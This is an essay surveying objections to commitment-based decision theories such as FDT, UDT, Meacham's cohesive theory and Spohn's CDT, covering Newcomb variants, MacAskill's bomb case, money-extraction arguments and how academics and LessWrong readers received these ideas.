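Causal decision theorists can agree that an agent does better by committing to one box before the prediction, and that a machine able to rewrite itself would make that commitment. They deny that this gives an uncommitted agent any reason to take one box. Much of the criticism since 2013 concerns this inference, and some critics also describe cases in which following the best policy looks disastrous. Causal decision theory has also faced new objections from people who found ways to take money from its followers.

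### Does a bound agent choose anything?

Schwarz describes an agent that has bound itself as merely carrying out a plan when it reaches the boxes. He concludes that the value of binding shows nothing about which choice is rational.

Schwarz also describes how people get from binding to a new decision theory. They first suggest that we should turn ourselves into agents who blindly take one box in any Newcomb problem. Then they extend the idea to every problem in which having some disposition is useful. Finally they drop the word "blindly", so that the agent deliberately picks an act because agents who do well are disposed to pick it. Schwarz counts Meacham's theory, FDT and Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory" among the resulting theories. The last step is the doubtful one, since it assumes that if forcing yourself to do something would be useful, you have a reason to do it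 freely.

Gauthier could answer that his constrained maximizer makes choices and is not an automaton. The constrained maximizer judges whether the other person will keep the agreement, sees that he could cheat, and keeps it anyway. Other people detect the way he deliberates. This answers the charge that nobody is choosing, but Gauthier still relies on the inference that acts are rational if they come from useful dispositions, which Parfit's examples had already weakened.

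Meacham is in a better position because he doesn't rely on that inference. His theory uses binding only to identify a strategy, and the case for following that strategy is that the theory gives better verdicts than its rivals. His agent also deliberates at the boxes, by working out which act the best strategy assigns to her present situation. So Schwarz's point doesn't refute Meacham's theory, but it does mean that someone who finds the theory's verdicts unattractive can't be argued into it by pointing out how useful binding would be.

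In *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory*, Bermúdez argues that making room for resolute choice creates a related conflict between two uses of a theory of rationality, assessing agents and guiding them. Someone looking back on the whole evening can admire a woman who left a party at eleven as planned. But at eleven she needed to know what to do, and by then she wanted to stay.

Plans can also do worse than choices made along the way. In a case that Schwarz calls Middle Knowledge, an agent can go through a left door to a box with $7, or through a right door to a black box and a white box, of which she must take one. A psychologist has worked out which of the two she would take and has put $10 in it, but she has no idea which one that is. Under CDT, planning to go right and take a particular box is worth only $5, whichever box it is, so the best plan is to go left. Yet going right without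 planning which box to take is worth about $10, because the money is in whichever box she would end up taking. A follower of CDT would therefore get $7 if she bound herself at the start and $10 if she left the second choice open. An evidential ranking of plans avoids this, since planning to take the black box is evidence that the psychologist put the money there.

### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz's demon, discussed earlier with Meacham's theory, pays people $1,000,000 more if they would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Schwarz calls the case Newcomb's Revenge and uses it against the claim that one-boxers do better overall. That claim assumes that their disposition matters only when they meet Newcomb's predictor, and Schwarz sees no reason to think people are more likely to meet the predictor than the demon.

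How much this matters depends on how often each case comes up. If a person meets Newcomb's predictor n times and the demon r times, and neither makes mistakes, being a one-boxer is worth

999,000n − 1,000,000r

dollars more than being a two-boxer. When the cases are equally common, the two-boxer is slightly ahead. If the predictor is ten times as common, the one-boxer is ahead by $8,990,000 for every demon.

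A commenter on the post argued that the predictor is far more common than demons who punish trustworthy people, citing an essay in which Nate Soares claims that Newcomblike problems are everywhere. People constantly judge each other's character and decide on that basis whether to make themselves vulnerable. Someone who can be trusted not to exploit that vulnerability gets the large reward and gives up a little money.

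Schwarz apparently replies that such examples seem common only if we assume that people care about nothing but money, pleasure or years in prison. People also care about integrity, their reputation and the person they are dealing with. In the hitchhiker example, getting home is worth 10 and the reward costs 2. If shame at breaking his word would take away 3, the hitchhiker ends up with 8 if he pays and 7 if he cheats. So according to CDT, he should pay, and the driver can see that he will.

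I find this a good explanation of why ordinary trust is no embarrassment to CDT.

It doesn't help an agent that cares only about money, such as a simple bargaining program, for which the relative frequency of predictors and demons still matters. But it does suggest that designers could give a machine values like the hitchhiker's instead of a new decision theory.

Defenders of FDT might call the demon unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares count a problem as fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the dilemma at hand, and the demon's payments depend on a different dilemma. Schwarz overlooks this difference when he considers the two cases "completely analogous". But an agent choosing a policy for its whole life has to care about both cases, whether or not they are fair, so what it would have bound itself to do depends on which predictors it expects to meet.

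The same is true of tests that rank decision theories by results. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) includes an experiment in which a learning agent chooses a whole policy for Newcomb's problem. With the payoffs used, the agent learned to take one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and both boxes when it was lower, which was the best policy in each case. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proposes to measure a theory's performance by imposing it on a whole population of agents, and introduces a "personal decision theory" that is optimal by this measure under certain assumptions. A two-boxer can accept such results because they concern which policy to give an agent. Adding enough of Schwarz's demons to the test could also change which policy does best.

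### Does the decision come too late?

Spohn's argument requires the agent to have decided before the prediction, but in the usual story she starts deliberating afterwards. Spohn claims that she was committed all along. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), who share his conclusion, call it artificial in *The philosopher's paradox* to place the decision at the time when the predictor examines her, since she may change her mind several times after that.

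They propose treating the decision as a process that starts before the prediction and ends with the act. The first stage is then the common cause that Spohn needs. The coherence of a rational person's beliefs, desires and intentions over time holds the stages together. They compare this to a golf swing. The follow-through can't affect the ball, which is already in the air. But a golfer with a sore shoulder who tries to stop right after impact will keep hitting bad shots, because she can't swing properly while planning to stop.

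The comparison with a golf swing explains why nobody can reliably plan to look like a one-boxer and then take both boxes. It is less helpful after the ball has been hit. If a golfer has swung properly and feels a sudden pain after impact, she should stop, and stopping won't affect her shot. Viger and colleagues would say that a sudden switch to two boxes is irrational because it conflicts with the player's psychological history. But that depends on her history, since a lifelong two-boxer who takes both boxes is acting coherently.

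They also consider a player who falls ill just before the game and sends a friend whom the predictor has never examined. They agree that the friend should take both boxes, and they consider it a strength of their view that they treat her differently from the player. A two-boxer sees no relevant difference between the two women, since neither can change what is in the box.

In a footnote, they extend their view to predictions made in the remote past, if the predictor can trace the chain of causes leading to the choice. But most of that chain lies outside the agent's mind, so its beginning isn't a stage of her decision. The common cause is then something like Eells's hidden factor, and Spohn himself recommends taking both boxes in that case.

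Poellinger (2013), in *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, avoids the problem of timing by doing without an early decision. He adds non-causal knowledge to the causal graph, in the form of undirected links that he calls "epistemic contours". In his dissertation, Poellinger gives the example of converting between units. Changing a temperature in Celsius changes it in Fahrenheit too, although neither number causes the other. When an agent imagines intervening on a variable, it cuts the causal arrows leading into that variable but leaves the contours in place. Poellinger's graph of Newcomb's problem contains these connections:

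- decision → act → payoff
- prediction → filling of the boxes → payoff
- act — prediction (an epistemic contour)

Supposing that one takes one box therefore also sets the prediction to one box, and the agent should take one.

Poellinger objects that Spohn's model adds a predisposition that isn't in Newcomb's story, so that deciding becomes discovering an inclination one already had. He also asks what the arrow from the act to the prediction in Spohn's reduced graph could mean. If it stands for another common cause, he sees the start of an infinite regress, and if the agent merely observes that the variables are correlated, the reasoning is evidential. Spohn can answer the regress objection, because the arrow only represents a common cause that his full graph already contains. The objection about the predisposition is harder to answer, for the same reasons that "committed all along" is hard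 to believe.

Poellinger's own model also has a weakness, because its contour links an act one to one with yesterday's prediction of it and so assumes a perfect predictor. Temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit always correspond because they describe a single fact, but an act and a prediction of it are separate events, and a predictor who is right 99% of the time is sometimes wrong. Poellinger admits that letting information travel backwards in time wouldn't hold up as physics, and defends it as true to our concept of prediction. But two-boxers deny that the agent should hold this link fixed when considering what to do, so they have no reason to accept the graph.

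### A bomb in plain view

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) contains the best-known case against acting on the best policy. In it, you are the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. Nobody will ever predict your behavior again.

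CDT and EDT both tell you to pay the $100. FDT tells you to take Left and burn. As a policy, taking Right costs $100 almost every time, whereas taking Left costs nothing unless the predictor makes a mistake. If your life is worth V dollars to you, Left is the better policy as long as

V / 10²⁴ < 100

so you would have to value your life at more than 10²⁶ dollars to prefer a policy of taking Right. The evidential form of Meacham's theory agrees with FDT if your initial credences leave the prediction open.

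MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the option with the best result if you are certain what each option will lead to. Here you know that Left means death and Right means losing $100, so the principle requires choosing Right.

The original story doesn't specify what the simulated person sees. If she sees an empty Left box, she takes it, so a bomb in Left means the predictor has made a mistake. An updateless agent can then take Left when it is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* avoids this problem by specifying that the predictor forecasts what you would do on seeing the bomb.

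Demski, who had commented on a draft of the critique, replied that UDT is optimal in a clear sense, because its policy has the highest expected value by the agent's prior credences. He thinks anyone who poses a decision problem should say how agents come to face it, and that we should then judge an agent by how it does across that whole process. In the bomb problem, nearly everyone who would take Left finds no bomb there, so on this view the person who burns is like a gambler who accepted excellent odds and lost.

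Unlike the gambler, who cannot take back the bet, you can still take Right. Demski's reply explains why Left was the better policy, and MacAskill can accept that, but it doesn't explain why you should stick to the policy once you know you are in the exceptional case. This is the same complaint about old credences, with much more at stake than $1,000.

Commenters on MacAskill's post also discussed whether the dispute depends on how much you care about yourself in particular. If the simulation also sees a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. Choosing Left saves the real person $100 if you are the simulation, but kills you if you are real. Someone who cares equally about every copy of herself should choose Left, because the chance of a mistaken prediction is so small. Someone who cares only about whichever person she is should choose Right, because if she is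 the simulation, she is about to end and neither choice affects her. UDT can't represent the second person's values, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking who in them is "me". Humans may well have such values, but designers could choose not to give them to an AI.

One participant objected that even the selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. Another answered that she hadn't done so. This brings the argument back to where Schwarz's objection began, but it identifies a point on which the two sides may really disagree. The argument doesn't cover every version of the case, since a predictor might make a forecast without creating anyone who could wonder whether she is real.

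MacAskill prefers Global CDT, which applies CDT separately to acts, dispositions, rules and anything else one might evaluate. It can imply that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is the right act and that a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* replies that this gives no reason to pay in counterfactual mugging if you had never considered such a case before learning how the coin landed. The agent in the essay takes Left out of loyalty to its past self, and feels it could never live with betraying that self. But if the agent cares that much about loyalty, the betrayal can be treated in CDT as a bad consequence, just like the hitchhiker's shame. The choice of Left then no longer depends on a special theory of commitment.

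MacAskill also doubts that FDT recommends one box in most versions of Newcomb's problem. A predictor might base her forecast on your nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She isn't running anything like your decision procedure, so FDT seems to recommend both boxes. Demski suggested that defenders could accept this. It fits the idea of binding, because no commitment would change a forecast based on your nationality. MacAskill thinks FDT then loses much of its motivation, since people who favor one box don't seem to care how the predictor makes her forecast.

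He also argues that there may be no fact about whether two things run the same procedure. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. It computes something different if the sign means there what it means here, but the same thing in another notation if the sign's meaning is reversed. This is a problem for FDT's account of what depends on a choice, but not for Meacham's theory, which doesn't rely on whether two things run the same procedure.

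### Selling boxes to causal decision theorists

In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT ends up with less money than a one-boxer, but never with less than she started with. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe an offer on which she can expect to lose money. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box that the buyer was predicted not to take. The seller's predictions are right 75% of the time.

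Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains the money only 25% of the time, so he loses $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on average. But under CDT, he evaluates the boxes using his credences about a prediction he can no longer affect. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his credences that the seller predicted he would buy nothing, the first box or the second. The first box is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is at least a half. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from that box, so he buys it.

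The seller doesn't need to be very accurate. If she is right 60% of the time, she can put $2.25 in the box instead of $3. The buyer then expects to gain at least 12.5 cents, but the seller gains 10 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against people and won 61% more often than it lost.

They then turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer foresees that he will otherwise buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so under CDT he pays. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

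### Would binding have helped?

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the buyer can't commit himself on Monday, and point out that he could avoid the certain loss if he could. Under the Binding Principle, the loss would therefore not count against CDT. But this is a weak defence, because a buyer who follows CDT wouldn't bind himself to buy nothing. The seller has already made the prediction by Monday, so the buyer would still value one of the boxes at $0.50 or more and would bind himself to buying it. If the seller's forecast is just as accurate for a buyer who binds himself, the buyer would exchange a certain loss of 20 cents for an average loss of 25 cents.

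Binding would solve the problem only if the buyer could do it before Sunday. He would then commit to buying nothing, because the commitment would influence the prediction. The same holds for a version of CDT that follows the policy the agent would have chosen at the outset. Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate the difficulty with an agent who decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, is observed by a predictor on Friday, and faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If the agent follows the policy it would have chosen at its first decision, it should take one box on Saturday, because that decision came before the predictor observed it. Without the Thursday decision it should take both boxes, and it is hard to see why a choice about a peppermint should make this difference.

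They also imagine that the buyer's wife makes Monday's decision. The couple share a bank account and have the same beliefs, and both follow CDT, so she pays the 20 cents. A policy for one person doesn't obviously help here. Meacham's global version ranks strategies for several people together, and its evidential form implies that she should refuse and he should buy nothing.

In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist can explain why her advice changes over time. Once the prediction is made, she can no longer influence what is in the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that no similar loss of influence occurs between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer's advice changes only because he treats Tuesday's choice as something to predict on Monday and something to decide on Tuesday.

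Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, replies that this argument relies on the wrong version of CDT. On the version he prefers, an option is rational only if it still looks best once the agent has chosen it. Neither box meets this condition, because deciding on one makes the other look better, and buying nothing doesn't meet it either. The buyer should therefore remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the box the buyer takes is full at least half the time, so the buyer profits on average and has no reason to pay on Monday.

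Schwarz thinks that if she can foresee it, there may be no rational choice on Tuesday. Paying 20 cents on Monday would then be a sensible precaution against a foolish purchase. On this view, CDT does not recommend a sure loss, but it also gives no advice to a predictable buyer. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider such buyers important because anyone with a deterministic program's source code can predict what it will do.

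*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) finds similar instability in a two-stage problem that combines Newcomb's boxes with a bet on the prediction. An agent who tentatively decides to take one box expects the predictor to have foreseen this, and taking both then looks better. The instability arises whether the agent applies CDT to the first choice alone or to whole strategies, so choosing a complete plan doesn't always prevent it.

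Oesterheld and Conitzer also suggest a way for the buyer to refuse the seller's boxes without binding himself or one-boxing. He could use several sets of credences and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. If the first box is probably empty on one set and the second is probably empty on another, he buys neither. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both is better there on any credences. So the sale is a serious objection to the usual form of CDT, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone should take one box.

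Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* presents another sequence of choices in which followers of CDT lose money. In Schwarz's summary, an agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A reliable predictor has put $0 in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next one, and a debt of $100 in the one before. Suppose the agent has taken A. If the predictor foresaw a swap, A holds the debt and B is empty. If she foresaw no swap, A is empty and B holds $100. Either way, B is worth $100 more than A, so CDT recommends paying $60 to swap. If the prediction was right, a follower of CDT ends up with an empty box and loses $60, while a follower of EDT keeps the first box and breaks even.

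Gallow compares the agent at different times to different people who ruin a shared resource. Schwarz doubts the comparison, because people who all want the same total don't behave that way. He thinks the setup simply favors followers of EDT, as Newcomb's problem does. In repeated trials, an observer would see the predictor putting $0 in the first box for followers of EDT and a $100 debt for followers of CDT. This is the old reply to "why ain'cha rich?", and it is no stronger or weaker here than in Newcomb's problem.

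*Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, given the assumptions about belief behind these charges of inconsistency, every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates is also inconsistent over time. If so, a theory's inconsistency is weaker evidence against it than it first appears.

The conflict between the best policy and the best later choice also arises without predictors. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, study rules that econometricians choose before seeing their data, such as the rule that minimizes the greatest possible regret. After seeing the data, a researcher may want to depart from the rule. Lim and Park propose two classes of criteria for choosing a rule that she will still want to follow when the data arrive, instead of telling her to be resolute.

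## Who took up the arguments, and who did not

Academic philosophers and AI safety researchers have mostly developed these arguments separately. MacAskill began *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* by noting that many people in the rationality community, the network around LessWrong, took FDT very seriously while academic decision theorists did not. Academics had said little about it publicly, and he linked to one exception. LessWrong readers, for their part, were still discovering Spohn's work more than a decade after he first published his argument.

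### Who cites whom

One registry listed 17 citations of Spohn's 2012 paper in 2026, while the MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical research, lists only five. Judging by their titles, two of those five works are about Newcomb's problem or similar problems, two are about deliberation, prediction and intervention, and one is about belief revision. One of the first two concerns approval-directed agency, a proposed way of building AI systems.

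A few people have engaged with Spohn's argument. Poellinger tried to do without its early decision, and Viger and colleagues tried to make the timing of that decision more plausible. Fewer people have examined Meacham's theory closely, although Greene worked out what its causal version implies for someone who doesn't know what time it is.

Schwarz is unusual in discussing both Meacham and Spohn. He reads Spohn as recommending that people bind themselves to taking one box before they know they will face the problem. That isn't quite Spohn's position, since Spohn's agent takes one box for its own reasons and not as an automaton.

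The MIRI researchers knew about this work. *Functional Decision Theory* cites Spohn, Meacham and Gauthier in one sentence that lists people who had explored ideas "reminiscent of FDT". Its argument from precommitment, the part closest to Meacham, cites none of the three. Soares and Fallenstein had said more in 2015, when they explained why choosing a policy by its causal effects doesn't protect a machine from blackmail. According to Wei Dai, *Cheating Death in Damascus* also cites Meacham and Spohn.

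The Gauthier reference is to "Assure and Threaten", his 1994 essay about plans. The theory in *Morals by Agreement* would have been a better match for FDT, because neither requires an earlier plan.

### LessWrong readers discover Spohn

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the organization that became MIRI, wrote on LessWrong that Spohn had found the algorithm of timeless decision theory before Yudkowsky did. Spohn and Yudkowsky both used Pearl's causal graphs, added a node for the agent's deliberation, and looked for the value of that node that gives the highest expected utility. Muehlhauser didn't think Yudkowsky had known about Spohn's work.

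Muehlhauser's comment seems to have made little impression. About eleven years later, a reader who had just been referred to Spohn's 2012 paper hoped it wouldn't turn out to be a case of "changing CDT and calling the result CDT". After eight pages, the same reader was impressed by the paper's clarity and thought the result could reasonably be classified as a form of CDT. Another reader was astounded never to have heard of Spohn, who seemed to have had most of the important insights before LessWrong existed. That reader then searched the site and found the comment.

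The worry about the name was reasonable, because Spohn's argument for one-boxing depends on a change to the rule for simplifying his graph, and a traditional causal decision theorist has no reason to accept that change.

Other readers doubted that anyone can decide in advance. One argued that an earlier decision is just a recommendation from one's past self, which is why people who swear to do the dishes tomorrow often don't. Another answered that when he got tired partway through a long trip, he had stopped to rest so that his determination to cover 100 miles could overcome his fatigue. The first reader replied that the traveler had still made the real choice at the stop.

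A third reader thought commitment was trivially possible, since a program can store a decision and look it up later. The skeptic agreed that an AI might do this, but had been talking about people. The example of the trip shows that people can stick to decisions when they are tired. Spohn needs more than that, because his one-boxer has to stick to a decision when she can see that abandoning it would gain her $1,000.

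The readers also discussed Spohn's 1977 argument that a decision model shouldn't contain probabilities for the agent's own acts. We can normally infer someone's credences from the odds at which they will bet. But suppose you can win 1,000 marks by betting that you will wear shorts outdoors this winter. If the prize is worth the cold, you take the bet and put on the shorts. Your willingness to bet shows how much you value the prize, not how likely you thought the act was beforehand. One reader thought Spohn had since abandoned this view, but Spohn still excludes such probabilities from the model an agent uses to choose an act.

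### A referee's report on FDT

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz published his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, which had already been through one round of revisions at a philosophy journal. He had recommended accepting a resubmission with major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper. He wanted to explain why functional decision theory had trouble winning acceptance among academics, which he treated as a separate question from whether it was true.

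Schwarz thinks functional decision theory (FDT) is false. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you know you will never be in such a situation again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice "insane", since you are already being blackmailed and nothing you choose can change that. He admits that this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

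His more original case is about a man deciding whether to have children. Children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose a happy life is worth 100 to him, a miserable one 60, and never existing 0. Suppose also that if FDT recommended against having children, there is a 50% chance that he would never have been born. Under FDT, not having children then has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 = 50 and having them has a value of 60, so FDT recommends having them.

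In this case, following FDT differs from doing what one would have bound oneself to do, because the man could never have made a commitment that influenced his father. A commenter argued that the case is impossible if the father's choice always matches the son's, because each generation would need an earlier one that had already made the sacrifice. Schwarz replied that he meant the match to be imperfect. That makes the case consistent, and it is hard to see what the man gains by following FDT.

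Schwarz said that his disagreement was no reason to reject the paper, since he is rarely convinced by the arguments in published papers. As a referee, he complained about its clarity, coherence and treatment of earlier work. For example, the paper sometimes has the agent suppose that she performs an act, and sometimes that FDT recommends it. These suppositions differ because FDT can recommend an act that the agent never performs. If FDT recommends refusing blackmail, the agent probably never gets a blackmail letter, so she never refuses one.

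He also found too little in the paper about how to suppose something mathematically impossible. In mathematics, anything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT had a different output in Newcomb's problem, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. The paper also did not explain whether the agent should keep FDT's outputs for other problems fixed. If she shouldn't, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

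Schwarz asked why the agent couldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act, an ordinary claim that could be true or false. This would remove the impossible suppositions but bring FDT close to Meacham's theory. On a causal reading, FDT would then no longer recommend taking one box when the prediction was made before the agent's birth.

In his report, Schwarz also complained that the paper didn't mention *Morals by Agreement* or Fisher's disposition-based decision theory, which he considers close to FDT. He found the paper's attacks on CDT and EDT largely unoriginal, superficial or mistaken. He denied that the editors had rejected the paper because its authors were outsiders, and mainly blamed its presentation. He added that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions.

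LessWrong readers were not persuaded by Wolfgang Schwarz's criticism of functional decision theory (FDT). One reader responding to the link post *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)* attributed it to confusion about the theory. A commenter called dxu argued that a person who seems to be facing a blackmailer might be a hypothetical version of herself, and that her decision determines whether she is. In dxu's view, if she would refuse, she is probably in a situation that never really arises. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself. He also said that dxu had misread him, since he had called FDT counterintuitive and the arguments for it unpersuasive but had not claimed to refute it.

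### Acceptance by a journal

The *Journal of Philosophy* published *Cheating Death in Damascus* in May 2020, so the academic world was not closed to FDT. Levinstein, who wrote the paper with Soares, is an academic philosopher, and the paper does not use the self-modification argument. The journal's editors evidently did not consider the lack of a full account of subjunctive dependence a reason to reject it.

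Publication hasn't made FDT a standard option in decision theory, but it has weakened one explanation for the neglect, which is that the theory hadn't been stated precisely. In a 2018 interview on the *80,000 Hours* podcast, the philosopher Hilary Greaves said it was unclear what functional and updateless decision theory were supposed to be, because nobody had written them up as precisely as CDT and EDT usually are. She left open whether they offered a real competitor or just some intriguing ideas. Her point about precision is still fair for UDT, but FDT now has a peer-reviewed statement and a formula.

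### Dai asks what academia missed

After that paper appeared, Dai wrote on LessWrong that none of his ideas, including UDT, had a following in academia or had been rediscovered there. He wondered how large academia's blind spots were.

Kollin replied that the main problem was that UDT lacked a rigorous statement and a published paper, and quoted Greaves. He also doubted that it was as new as Dai thought, pointing to McClennen's resolute choice, Meacham's cohesive decision theory and Spohn's version of CDT. He noted that the journal had received Meacham's paper in 2008. Dai posted his theory in August 2009. Meacham's draft from May 2009 already contained "committal" decision theory, so Meacham can't have taken the idea from Dai.

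Another participant pointed out that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers resolute choice in its introductory article on dynamic choice, and asked Dai in return about LessWrong's blind spots. Dai thought this was unfair. He had seen Meacham's and Spohn's papers but had forgotten them because he had done little work on decision theory for several years. He thought each contained only part of UDT, and that neither had the agent choose without updating while also treating it as a computation.

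Dai accepted that Meacham's theory seems equivalent to updateless EDT or CDT, depending on its form. Someone else in the discussion called it basically the original UDT. Dai's narrower claim is more accurate, because Meacham does not discuss computations. Resolute choice is more distantly related. Kollin explained that it requires an agent to stick to the plan she preferred at the outset, but does not require her to rank plans by expected utility.

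Dai agreed that UDT lacked a rigorous formulation. He and others had failed to find one without serious open problems, he disliked writing academic papers, and FDT had seemed close enough. After the early excitement, he had come to see UDT as a promising research direction rather than a finished theory. He had expected at least some academics to become excited and then puzzled in the same way. Kollin saw no reason for philosophers to focus on this particular combination of ideas.

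### Why so few people took them up

Kollin suspected that cohesive decision theory gets little discussion because Meacham used it mainly as a counterexample and put most of his discussion of it in a footnote. This is probably part of the explanation, since readers looking for a new decision theory wouldn't expect to find one in the notes to a paper about binding. But Spohn also persuaded few people, even though he put his conclusion in the subtitle of a long article in *Synthese*. A LessWrong reader suggested that language was a barrier because Spohn is German, but that doesn't explain much, since he published the article in English.

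Lack of rigor explains some of the resistance to UDT and the early versions of FDT, but not the reception of Meacham or Spohn, who both gave formulas and defined their terms.

Disagreement about cases explains more, because it affects all of these theories. Kollin's impression was that most philosophers consider resolute choice irrational or don't think it makes sense, and he had seen no good argument for paying in counterfactual mugging. Someone who finds it crazy to leave $1,000 in plain view has little reason to work out the details of a theory that recommends it. Spohn avoids some of these verdicts, but philosophers who want to take one box can already follow EDT, and most committed causal decision theorists don't want to take one box. His natural audience is people who accept CDT but are unhappy that it recommends taking both boxes, as he was.

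The two communities also ask different questions. Kollin separated three, using a distinction he credited to Elliott Thornley: whether updateless choice is rational, whether people should build AI systems that choose this way, and whether advanced systems will commit themselves to it. The answers could differ. Dai wasn't sure whether he would pay in counterfactual mugging, but was more confident that we should build AIs that would. A philosopher can agree with him about AIs and still think UDT is a mistaken theory of rational choice.

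The Effective Altruism Forum essay that recasts these theories as accounts of commitment tries to use this difference. If FDT describes what people should commit themselves to, it needn't compete with CDT. The essay's author calls Meacham's theory the closest academic relative of FDT and praises the footnote as prescient, but thinks the theory seems unmotivated as an account of rational choice. The author sees Spohn as working on a different question, about what a choice should be taken to influence. The author also admits to not having read any of the academic papers under discussion in full.

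The proposal may make FDT easier for causal decision theorists to accept, but it gives up the distinctive feature of Meacham's theory, which was meant to apply to people who had made no commitment. The essay replies that people can make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been best to have committed to doing. It argues that this is early enough for humans, because nobody has yet predicted them in enough detail for their earlier selves to matter. That gives a follower of CDT a reason to make the commitment today, but the commitment does not help someone who first hears of it after the predictor has filled the boxes.
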